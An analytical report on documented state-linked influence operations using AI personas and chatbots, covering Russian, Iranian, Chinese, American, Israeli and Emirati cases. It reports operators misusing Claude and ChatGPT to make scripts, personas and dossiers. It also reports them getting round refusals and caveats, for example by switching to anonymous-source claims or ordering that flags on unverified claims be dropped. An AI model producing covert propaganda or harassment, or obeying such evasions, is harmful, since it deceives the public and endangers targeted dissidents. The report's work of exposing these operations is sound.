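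Meta says Doppelganger diversified because of pressure from Meta's defences. That is plausible, since years of blocked advertisements would give any operation a reason to try something else. But Meta is judging its own work, and a new client or budget could have had a similar effect.

Other Russian operators also posed as pollsters. Meta removed a network that ran made-up opinion research pages and local personas aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa. Some of the people behind it had previously been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, which shut down in 2023. About 64,600 accounts followed its Pages, far more than followed the Burke Institute. Meta attributed the network to Russian individuals and did not name a state client.

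### CopyCop and self-hosted models

Researchers say that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites also known as Storm-1516, uses self-hosted AI models, which run on machines its operators control. An AI company would therefore never see status reports like those that exposed other operators, so investigators have to rely on the published sites and any leaks.

The operators of "Stop News", by contrast, returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. OpenAI (2025) could see that they were also making advertisements for unlicensed online gambling, which suggested that they were a commercial firm selling influence alongside ordinary marketing. CopyCop's operators may also have other business, but a chatbot's records will not show it.

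### Radio in the Central African Republic

The Politology operation in the Central African Republic had a real newsroom at Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Wagner created in 2017. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts that looked like the work of a local journalist. The content favoured Russia, Wagner and the country's government, and attacked France and the opposition. The operator coordinated with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS, and told Claude to avoid formatting habits that make text recognisable as AI-generated.

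According to Anthropic, the operators also obtained airtime for their material on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. Listeners would hear Russian state material as part of ordinary national programming.

Besides broadcasting, the operator kept updated files on opposition politicians and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. The operator also asked Claude for content naming real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Staff contracts drafted with Claude required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent".

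The evidence for Russian state direction is stronger here than in any other Russian case in the table except possibly Doppelganger. Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had already investigated the network and independently confirmed who was involved. In July 2026 the project reported finding invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the country. Lautman also describes an investigation by the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories, published in February, that used leaked internal documents to show that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology, with more than 60 operatives recruiting journalists and paying local media. Anthropic and the outside investigators therefore reached compatible conclusions from different records, although the claim about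 the intelligence service depends heavily on the leak.

### Sputnik and RIA Novosti

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users supplied content to Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a state news agency. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, so readers might think several newsrooms had confirmed them. The same user spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

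An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write on-screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts from material supplied by Russian newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. At least one item went on air. The same group of cases included the contractor, mentioned earlier, who supplied Sputnik's Spanish service and a supposedly independent Telegram channel.

Apart from that Telegram channel, the deception consisted of a chain of outlets that made one source look like several. In one state-media case, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

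To identify the users, Anthropic compared what Claude had written with what the outlets published. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly. Such a match is good evidence that the user's work reached the outlet. However, outsiders can read only the published text, so they still have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of who the users were. The matched items ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

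### Iran's propaganda institutions

The three Iranian cases in Anthropic's report come closest to showing government involvement. One user belonged to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry and sends cultural attachés abroad. Another worked for the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a north-eastern province. That office ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

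All three used Claude more for planning and administration than for writing posts. It helped them prepare doctrine manuals, campaign plans, timetables for amplifying messages, databases of foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures, and "persona systems", or schemes for the characters through which the institutions would speak. The users tied their work to the state doctrine of "explanatory jihad", under which propaganda is both a religious and a strategic duty. The ministry's documents described a nine-part programme of influence abroad. Its author wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". Undisclosed personas serve this purpose by letting an institution direct a message without appearing to be its source. The operations worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

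The Mashhad command room also ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or "Catapult", aimed at Iranians at home. Dozens of activists in several provinces repackaged material that Iran's security services had already made public. They used personas with no visible connection to those services, which hid the source of the claims from readers. Paid campaigns then spread the material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, including some tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

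During the 2026 war, the Bina user's operation attributed false claims to the American research organisations Brookings, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The user also generated messages in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson. Anthropic treats these messages as impersonation. They may well be, but the user could also be an official in one state body drafting statements for another with its consent.

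Anthropic identified the institutions partly from the users' own disclosures and branded documents. It also confirmed the roles of the two people leading the command room through public sources, and used both public sources and account data for the Bina official. It saw channels aligned with the IRGC distributing some of the content. Anthropic selected and interpreted all this evidence, so the cases still depend on one company's judgment. But "run by officials" is the right grade, because impostors would have had to fake a good deal of the evidence for no obvious reward.

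Other Iranian networks lack such documentation. Meta removed a network of 118 Facebook and Instagram accounts and Pages that posed as several local news outlets in Azerbaijan. Its Instagram accounts had about 77,200 followers. Each outlet covered a single subject, such as religion or criticism of the EU, and avoided openly praising Iran. The operators made videos in which AI-generated characters criticised the Azerbaijani government's domestic policies. Meta traced the network to Azerbaijanis living in Iran, who could have been working for the Iranian state or acting on their own convictions. Meta was similarly cautious about the network of invented Americans that AI agents reportedly ran.

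## What has China been documented doing?

Documented Chinese operations rely more than Russian and Iranian ones on large numbers of throwaway accounts, many of which exist to harass particular critics. Operators in Russia and Iran put much of their effort into a few respectable fronts, such as a columnist or a research institute. The Chinese pattern goes back to Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts that attacked Hong Kong's protesters and Chinese dissidents abroad. Meta attributed the network in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. US officials have also described a Chinese campaign run by AI agents, though little about it is public. The most detailed evidence of Chinese operations comes from one ChatGPT user and one leak.

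### "Cyber special operations"

The ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement had status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad. In one report, the user wrote that 300 operators were working in a single province. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces, so OpenAI's figure of "at least hundreds" of staff may be cautious.

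The user said the teams' thousands of accounts had made millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and tens of thousands on more than 300 foreign platforms. By those figures, most of the posting was domestic.

Nobody has a reliable total for Chinese fake accounts abroad. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, cites an allegation by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on X alone. That figure is about a thousand times the count by Two Six Technologies, but it may include dormant accounts and ordinary spam.

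According to the user, the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling targets, translation, writing and internal paperwork. Teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. It is also unclear which of the fake accounts posted AI-written text, and therefore how many of them were AI personas.

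The user's updates mentioned more than 100 tactics. Some were familiar, such as flooding a conversation with irrelevant posts or spreading false stories about a dissident. Operators also attacked targets personally by hacking their livestreams, trying to damage their mental health and harassing their families. They filed false complaints to get accounts removed, sometimes with AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence.

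Several of these claims match public evidence. The user said operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service reported such posts in 2023. The user also described a website, which they called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that exposed the personal details of more than 20 dissidents. The same unusual name appears on the logo of a site that OpenAI linked to Spamouflage in 2024.

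One of the tactics was impersonation, which doesn't require AI because the name and photograph already exist. The user claimed that operators had created dozens of copies of the X account of Hui Bo, another critic, so that people searching for him would find the copies. When investigators searched X for his name, the top results were accounts that used his name and picture but were not his. They also found five apparent impersonations of him on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, all created on 5 December 2024. The user said the aim on Bluesky was to take dissidents' identities before they could start using the platform.

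Other claims are much harder to check. Operators supposedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. The user also quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged documents from a US county court and sent them to a social media company, hoping it would take down an account. The official admitted that they had not completed this attempt.

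The user had access to an unusual amount of information for someone merely boasting, and the US Justice Department had accused Chinese police officers of similar harassment in 2023. Both points support grading the case as "run by officials". But OpenAI has described the status reports without publishing them, and has not named the user, the unit or the province.

The user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. This low figure is one of the more believable numbers because an operator trying to impress a superior would be unlikely to invent it.

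Public engagement is a poor measure of how well harassment works, though, because abuse can work even if only the victim reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Hui was still active at the end of November 2025, although X had restricted his account. Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li" whom the operators had also targeted, was still active too.

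### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help design a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The draft had six parts:

- Post and amplify negative comments about her.
- Attack her position on immigration, using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints from supposed foreign residents.
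- Stir up pressure over the cost of living, through fake accounts and local internet users.
- Accuse her of far-right leanings.
- Encourage anger at US tariffs, to distract from relations with China.
- Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. At the end of October the user returned and asked it to polish a status report. The report covered the first five topics but not Inner Mongolia, and claimed that operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

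OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found that it had appeared in small quantities from late October on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork. The posts used memes to accuse Takaichi of far-right connections, including one that showed her pasted into a photograph with the leader of a nationalist group. In November, a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese appeared with the same memes. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated.

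The user's knowledge of the hashtag is the strongest evidence in the case, because the hashtag had hardly spread and very few people would have known of it, whereas anyone could have read about the fake obituary in the news. The user had also outlined most of the campaign before it began. One X account links the campaign to the wider harassment. Before its anti-Takaichi tweets in November, its only posts were nine replies to Li Ying in January, several of them insulting him and a human rights group he had quoted.

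Hardly anyone saw the posts. A YouTube channel posted the same video of Takaichi three times, and no copy had more than four views by 28 November. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and most of the tweets had no engagement. These figures may understate the original reach, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. But the quick removals also left those accounts little time to find an audience.

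The Chinese government denied the accusation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said on 26 February 2026 that she did "not see any basis for this accusation", Bloomberg reported. The next day she rejected the allegations as completely groundless, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). That headline calls the user an official, but OpenAI said only that the user was associated with law enforcement. A general denial would be expected whether or not the accusation were true, so it is weak evidence.

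### GoLaxy

Vanderbilt University has released to the public 399 pages of internal files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells analysis of online opinion. A colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt researcher, a link to the files in April 2025, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them.

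The files describe a "smart propaganda system" that the company calls GoPro. Its developers described how it worked in a script for a presentation to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body that founded GoLaxy. They said the system collected posts and news about a region, picked out the day's sensitive political events, and identified and profiled the people and organisations driving each event. It then helped staff write a response, for instance by producing several reworded versions of one article, and distributed the material through accounts on foreign platforms. According to the script, in the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *GoLaxy Documents*, the team had "several hundred" human-like bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram.

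In a separate set of slides, each persona, or "virtual person", had a nationality, a language, a time zone, interests, a social role and political leanings, and the software matched the account's everyday activity to them. Some accounts were meant to last, while others were for gaining influence, advertising or flooding discussions. The slides list 12 platforms, including LinkedIn, WhatsApp and Reddit.

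Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson describe more advanced activity by GoLaxy. In a Times essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also ran, they wrote that it was already conducting subtle AI-driven operations. Benson told The Record that GoLaxy's personas were tailored and highly adaptable, and the article says DeepSeek's AI powers them.

The public evidence for that is thinner than for the rest. The presentation script refers to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as a recent event, so the several hundred accounts it describes predate ChatGPT by about two years. The New York Times cites GoLaxy's website for the company's use of DeepSeek, and the website was describing GoLaxy's public platform. The newspaper could not tell from the files whether GoPro had automatically generated and distributed targeted propaganda. GoLaxy could well have combined its old accounts with newer models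 since then, but that is an inference.

#### Whom it profiled

GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. All those named in the files were Republicans, though GoLaxy probably collected information on Democrats too. It also tracked more than 2,000 American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump, as well as journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs. The New York Times could not establish how detailed the profiles were. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

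Profiling therefore does not prove that there was an influence campaign. One of the later files, dated March 2024, specifies a system with a template for following the US presidential election, including the candidates' schedules and the swing states. The system is a dashboard for analysts, and governments have ordinary reasons to want one.

The profiling in Hong Kong was closer to an influence operation. The developers said they had monitored 180,000 Twitter users there. From these users and a much larger group elsewhere, they said they had identified over 3,000 people involved in two political controversies, one over the security law. They wrote that the system then allowed a rapid counterattack against them.

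#### Deployment or sales pitch?

According to the script, several state bodies had used some of GoPro's technology, including the cabinet's Hong Kong and Macao office, the Ministry of State Security, a military intelligence bureau and front-line units of the force then responsible for information warfare. The speakers were asking the Academy's leaders for support, so they had an incentive to exaggerate. But they also admitted that they had taken only the first step and could not yet fully meet the state's needs for influencing opinion abroad. That admission is more credible than a boast, and the several hundred accounts they claimed is a modest number.

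Some evidence from outside the files also links GoLaxy to the Chinese state. Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming the company's work with Chinese intelligence and internal security agencies. The Wire China (2025) lists Communist Party cybersecurity offices in Tibet and Qinghai among GoLaxy's customers, along with "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence agencies often use to hide their names in procurement records. These customers may have bought only monitoring software.

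Ohlberg reports that researchers found the fake accounts identified in the files to be at an early stage and not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. It had shifted from bulk posting to making each account behave like one person, which is harder to detect but also harder to scale. The evidence therefore does not support the idea that GoLaxy was already running a large network of AI personas.

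According to the files, the company also used fake Facebook accounts during China's Covid lockdowns to amplify Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policies. The campaign made little apparent difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change those policies.

The evidence on Taiwan's January 2024 election is weaker. In a December 2023 report, GoLaxy analysed more than 634,000 posts and interactions from one week and recommended mobilising an online "army" to rebut the ruling party's charge that its main rival was selling out Taiwan to China. This shows that the company advised a covert campaign, but not that anyone carried it out.

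GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had not built a bot network or done any work related to Hong Kong or other elections, and that it was "not affiliated with any government agency or organization". Corporate records undermine the last claim. The Wire China found that government entities beneficially own almost a third of the company, and that its largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker. After the Times contacted GoLaxy, the company removed from its website references to its national security work for the government.

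Owning part of a company is not the same as directing it, however, and Defense One (2025) noted that direct government control had not been publicly confirmed. "Bought from a contractor" is the best grade for GoLaxy's influence work, though much of the evidence about its clients comes from GoLaxy itself.

GoLaxy is one of many vendors. Since 2016 the central government has required official bodies at every level to respond promptly to online controversies, and Ohlberg describes the crowded market that grew up to serve them. Courts, hospitals and tax offices buy monitoring services, and many vendors also sell software for managing teams of paid or volunteer commenters. Even products marketed as "smart" mostly depend on human operators. Authorities in minor cities now want their suppliers to cover Western platforms too, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use them.

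### Nine-emdash Line

The smaller operations that OpenAI has caught look much cruder than GoLaxy's plans. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who mass-produced posts about China's regional disputes. The name combines the "nine-dash line", which marks China's claims in the South China Sea, with the long dashes that ChatGPT left in the posts.

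In English, the accounts accused Vietnam of damaging the sea's environment and the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, of taking drugs. They supported the drug accusation with a video, not made with ChatGPT, that the Philippine government had already denounced as a deepfake or digitally altered. In Cantonese, they called Hong Kong democracy activists such as Jimmy Lai criminals and traitors. The operators also asked ChatGPT for lists of common Tibetan names and for help starting a TikTok challenge around the existing hashtag #MyImmigrantStory. Other operations had used lists of this kind to name fake accounts.

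In one exchange on X, an account attacked two Hong Kong activists and another account from the same network defended them. The operators may have wanted the exchange to look like a real argument. All the engagement with the original post came from their own accounts.

The personas were easy to spot because they used stock photographs or default usernames and recycled material from earlier Chinese operations. OpenAI rated the operation a two on the Breakout Scale, and most posts attracted little or no engagement. Philstar, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the network still running on X after the ChatGPT ban. The accounts resembled Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical link, so this case falls under the "country of origin" grade.

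### Data centres and tariffs

In June 2026 OpenAI exposed two more groups, both aimed at American technology policy. The first, called "Data Center Bandwagon", is the probable contractor to provincial governments mentioned earlier, and seems to belong to the market that Ohlberg describes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the group's users posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills.

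Their posts linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices and expressed a view that plenty of Americans sincerely hold, but misrepresented who was speaking. One set of prompts was for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's report about the auctions in which a grid operator secures future power supplies. Likely fake accounts on X then posted the images and comments.

The group's Chinese immigrant personas, presented as students, mothers, clerks, workers and investors in the US, were instead supposed to write to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now living there, and encourage videos about America's "dark side". OpenAI considered this a new tactic. If it had worked, a real person would have criticized the US to a real audience at the urging of fake fans. There is no published evidence that it worked.

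The same users tried to harass Li Ying, but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. They also had it edit a report on using Facebook. The report recommended "daily life" personas that would post about ordinary subjects and interact with one another to look natural. The published results on X were much less elaborate.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons accusing the US of using tariffs to dominate technology. The users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also wrote in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and some of their Chinese comments repeated antisemitic tropes. One user called the accounts a "water army", Chinese slang for coordinated commenters. The users' vocabulary suggested a link to the public security system, but OpenAI could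 not identify an employer, so this group also remains in the "country of origin" grade.

Related accounts on X posed as ChatGPT users and falsely claimed that their data had been stolen and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI's models did not appear to have written these posts. The company linked the accounts to the tariff group by their behaviour. For example, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it had appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

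OpenAI has a direct interest here because it needs data centres and was itself a target, but it judged the reach to be modest. It gave the tariff group the lowest score on the Breakout Scale, and most of the posts it identified had little or no visible engagement. It found no meaningful spread of the data-centre posts beyond the operation's own activity.

One of the tariff accounts had also posted images of Marcos that Nine-emdash Line accounts had shared earlier. The same people may have run both operations, or separate contractors may have shared material, but the overlap is too slight to tell which.

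## What have the United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates been documented doing abroad?

Investigators have also found fake personas promoting the interests of the United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), though AI companies' reports name these states less often than Russia, Iran or China. The American personas came first, and the only known use of AI was for their profile photos. The UAE case is documented in the most detail because the operator did much of the work in Claude.

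### The Pentagon's fake accounts

In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research firm Graphika published *Unheard Voice*, a study of well over 100 pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for manipulation. DiResta, who co-wrote the study, recalls in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) AI-generated profile photos, front media outlets and coordinated tweets aimed at the Middle East, Central Asia, Iran and Afghanistan. Almost nobody engaged with the content, some of which was wild rumour, such as a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing.

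The operators did not hide their sponsor very carefully. Some personas linked to websites whose footers named US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East.

A month after the study came out, The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had told military commands to review their covert influence work online. Officials worried that fake personas would damage American credibility even when the information they spread was true. The review is close to an admission that the accounts were the military's, since the Pentagon would have had little reason to respond this way to somebody else's. The researchers could not determine which contractors ran which accounts, so the case cannot be clearly classified as either "run by officials" or "bought from a contractor".

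The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* cites the outlet's December 2022 finding that US Special Operations Command had persuaded Twitter to permit a network of sham accounts, in violation of the company's own policies. The command oversees the military's elite units and has coordinated foreign influence operations for years.

Reuters found in 2024 that the US Defense Department had secretly run social media posts calling a Chinese Covid vaccine "fake", although the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. This was one of the most troubling American campaigns, but it may not have used AI. The Intercept recounts the episode without mentioning any use of AI.

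### From personas to paid advertising

A newer group of Pentagon-linked websites appears not to use fake personas to promote itself. Its origins go back to about 2008, when Special Operations Command launched a programme of foreign-language news sites that openly acknowledged their military sponsor. Congress nominally ended the funding in 2014, but the sites reappeared under new names with less prominent disclosures. In April 2026 Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, wrote about two more such sites, one in Arabic and one in Persian. DiResta then linked them to a network of seven, whose other sites publish in languages including Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian, Korean and Tagalog.

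The two sites that Biddle examined disclose US government funding but don't mention the military. Their social media profiles had no disclosure, and at least one used an AI-generated newscaster on Instagram. If the videos didn't label the newscaster as artificial, it was an undisclosed AI persona to anyone who watched on Instagram without visiting the website.

The network's main accounts on X received more than 67 million views. Over 56 million of these were on 227 tweets from Entorno Diario, a site aimed at Latin America that has since closed. Its English-language account posted similar material and received 2,426 views on 135 tweets. DiResta infers that somebody paid to promote the Spanish tweets, because views rose into the millions and then fell back to almost nothing. She could not check this directly because X has no comprehensive archive of advertisements.

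Firmer evidence comes from Google's archive, which shows General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor for the original 2008 programme, advertising all seven sites and an openly military one. Four of the seven also share a tracking code with an older site that lists Central Command as its sponsor. DiResta cautions that the advertising does not prove who commissioned the articles or controlled their content.

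Some of the authors may be invented. DiResta counted 55 names across the seven sites and could not verify 31 of them. One was the Chinese version of "Garfield", the cartoon cat, and another, "Aurora Lane", is the name of a journalist in the film *Passengers*. But writers may use pseudonyms for their own safety, and a real freelancer may have left no trace online. Nobody has shown that AI produced any of these authors, so they are not comparable to Hoskins and the other columnists that operators in Iran invented.

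The articles were mostly accurate, at least at Entorno Diario. DiResta used two language models to help review 42 articles the site had promoted on X, and found one major factual error. The slant came from the choice of subject and from misleading connections. About 70% of the 553 articles she recovered mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none appeared to portray China's role in the region favourably. One article connected a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delays in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to a more distant one.

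Users asked Grok, the AI assistant built into X, to check Entorno Diario's claims about 31 times. The replies that DiResta read assessed the individual claims, but none mentioned that the US government paid for the site. She found only one user across the whole network who had worked that out.

### What Special Operations Command wants to buy

Evidence of what the American military would like to do comes mainly from procurement documents in which Special Operations Command describes technology it hopes to buy. This is separate from evidence of what the military has done.

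In October 2022 the command added a section on propaganda to an existing wish list, which The Intercept reported on in March 2023. The command wanted "next generation" deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) for influence operations. It also wanted to take over internet-connected devices in homes and elsewhere to learn which messages the local population might accept. The command did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

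A 2024 document contains a request for online personas that would look like unique individuals. This is the most direct request for AI personas, because a request for deepfakes could also be for fakes of a real general or an event that never happened.

By 2025 the command wanted AI agents, according to the document that The Intercept reviewed, which covers purchases over the next five to seven years. The system it describes would collect online posts, analyse them and reply in line with the military's objectives. It would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material for friendly accounts to cite. If people tried to discredit the military's messages, the system would look into them and use what it found to write messages aimed at them personally. Planners would rehearse campaigns on AI replicas of individuals or whole societies.

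As described, this is close to the "swarm" that Schroeder and colleagues warned about and to what GoLaxy's developers told their Chinese sponsors they were building. But a wish list is weaker evidence than the sales script in which GoLaxy at least claimed to have several hundred working accounts. No contract or deployment is publicly known to have followed from any of the three American documents.

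Dan Lessard, a spokesperson for the command, told The Intercept that its online operations "do not target the American public" and comply with US law and policy, which generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans. His statement doesn't rule out using fake personas to address foreigners, and posts written for foreigners can easily reach Americans.

Lessard also said that the Pentagon's rules require human oversight and decision-making for AI. This is hard to reconcile with the document's justification for the purchase, which is that the online world moves too fast for military personnel to keep up. Someone could approve the general strategy and leave the replies to the agents, but then nobody would have decided what a particular persona told a particular reader.

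Specialists disagree about whether the US should build such a system. William Marcellino of RAND thinks large-scale AI campaigns by China and Russia probably require an AI response on the same scale. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replies that offensive and defensive uses rely on the same technology, so the Pentagon could use it exactly as its adversaries do. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, doubts it would work. He expects an AI model asked about an unfamiliar country to give its users the answers they want.

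John Tramazzo, a US Army lawyer, proposed a compromise in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He would permit deepfakes, including ones of invented people, to deceive an enemy in armed conflict, but not in peacetime competition, where he thinks the loss of credibility outweighs any benefit. His rule would prohibit the 2022 accounts in most of the countries they targeted. Much the same concern prompted the Pentagon's review, which makes the later requests for more convincing fakes harder to explain.

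### STOIC and the Israeli ministry

In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta said they had disrupted a campaign by STOIC, the Tel Aviv marketing firm that had used the same faces for several accounts. According to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, the accounts posed as Jewish students, African-Americans and concerned citizens to influence people in the US, Canada and Israel. They praised Israel's military and criticised the UN agency for Palestinian refugees and antisemitism at universities.

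The operators gave these personas AI-generated faces and used OpenAI's models to invent their names and biographies, and to write and edit comments and articles for Instagram, Facebook and X. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI and Meta identified the firm but not its client. The New York Times reported in June 2024, citing Israeli officials and documents, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. The ministry denied involvement. If the newspaper is right, the campaign belongs in the "bought from a contractor" grade. The officials and documents are better evidence of a client than anything OpenAI or Meta could see in their own records.

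OpenAI also found that some of the network's activity targeted elections in India. This had no obvious connection to the ministry's interests, so STOIC may have had other clients. A firm's link to one government therefore does not show that the government commissioned everything the firm did. IntelEye, the Israeli company whose agents commented on both sides of an election, has no confirmed government client.

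### PRISONBREAK

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), a study by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes PRISONBREAK, the group's name for a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts date from 2023, but almost all of their activity took place from January 2025 onwards, and they were still posting when the study came out that October.

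IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* reports that the operators combined invented people with AI-generated deepfakes. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the network began sharing pictures and videos of chaos in Iran. CyberScoop describes their authenticity as uncertain.

The study's main evidence about who the operators were includes the timing of the posts, which at least partly matched the Israeli military campaign. Ynetnews' *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* reports that activity peaked on 23 June, the day Israel's air force struck Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. That peak alone is not enough to identify the operators, because any opponent of the Iranian government might have posted more as the news came in. Timing is much stronger evidence if the operators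 must have prepared their material before the public knew about a strike.

Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues concluded in their study that the operator was "most likely" an Israeli government entity or a private subcontractor working closely with one. They did not choose between these two possibilities, which correspond to the first two grades of state involvement. Their conclusion is a judgment about which explanation fits best, since outside researchers cannot see who logged in to an account or paid for it. Israeli officials confirmed the strike on the prison, but this does not amount to acknowledging the network.

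IBTimes UK also reports that the Israeli news outlets Haaretz and TheMarker exposed a separate campaign around the same time, so PRISONBREAK may have been one of several efforts to turn Iranians against their government.

### Personas in storage

AI companies can sometimes catch a vendor early. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account belonging to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company, or to someone working for it. The user was building a system to track and classify social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Claude also wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for what were probably fake people, some supporting the Iranian government and others opposing it.

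Anthropic counted more than 255 synthetic accounts and thought the company was stockpiling them for later, but found no sign that anyone had used them. The accounts may have been meant for infiltration rather than influence. A company brochure, which Forbidden Stories found in leaked files in 2023, advertised fake accounts for infiltrating private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Believable political posts would have helped such an account gain a group's trust.

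The likely customers were in the Gulf, not in Israel. The system produced briefings in formal Arabic, written in the style of official government communications. They measured opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives. Anthropic did not identify a customer, so this case shows what a vendor was preparing to sell but not what any government did.

### The UAE and "Deadshot"

The strongest evidence against the UAE comes from one Claude user's work against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928. The user ran Claude on a private platform under the name "Deadshot". In hundreds of sessions, a file of standing instructions gave Claude the mission of helping to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally".

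Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) describes the operation as focused on this AI persona. But nothing suggests that the public ever met Deadshot, which was a role that Claude played for its operator. The deception of outsiders happened through other identities, and the work had five parts:

- The operator built and managed about 300 fake influencer accounts on social media.
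- A front organisation copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports that the state had written.
- Claude wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council.
- The operator compiled detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.
- Other files covered UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the council, who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

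The UAE is openly hostile to the Muslim Brotherhood. In January 2026 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *UAE Welcomes U.S. Designation of Several Muslim Brotherhood Branches as Terrorist Organizations*, praised the American decision to list branches in Lebanon, Jordan and Egypt. The operation mainly concealed who was speaking. One of its internal reports called the "independence" of the influencer accounts their "greatest strategic asset". But on 4 June 2026 accounts on X did not look independent, because they posted almost identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists.

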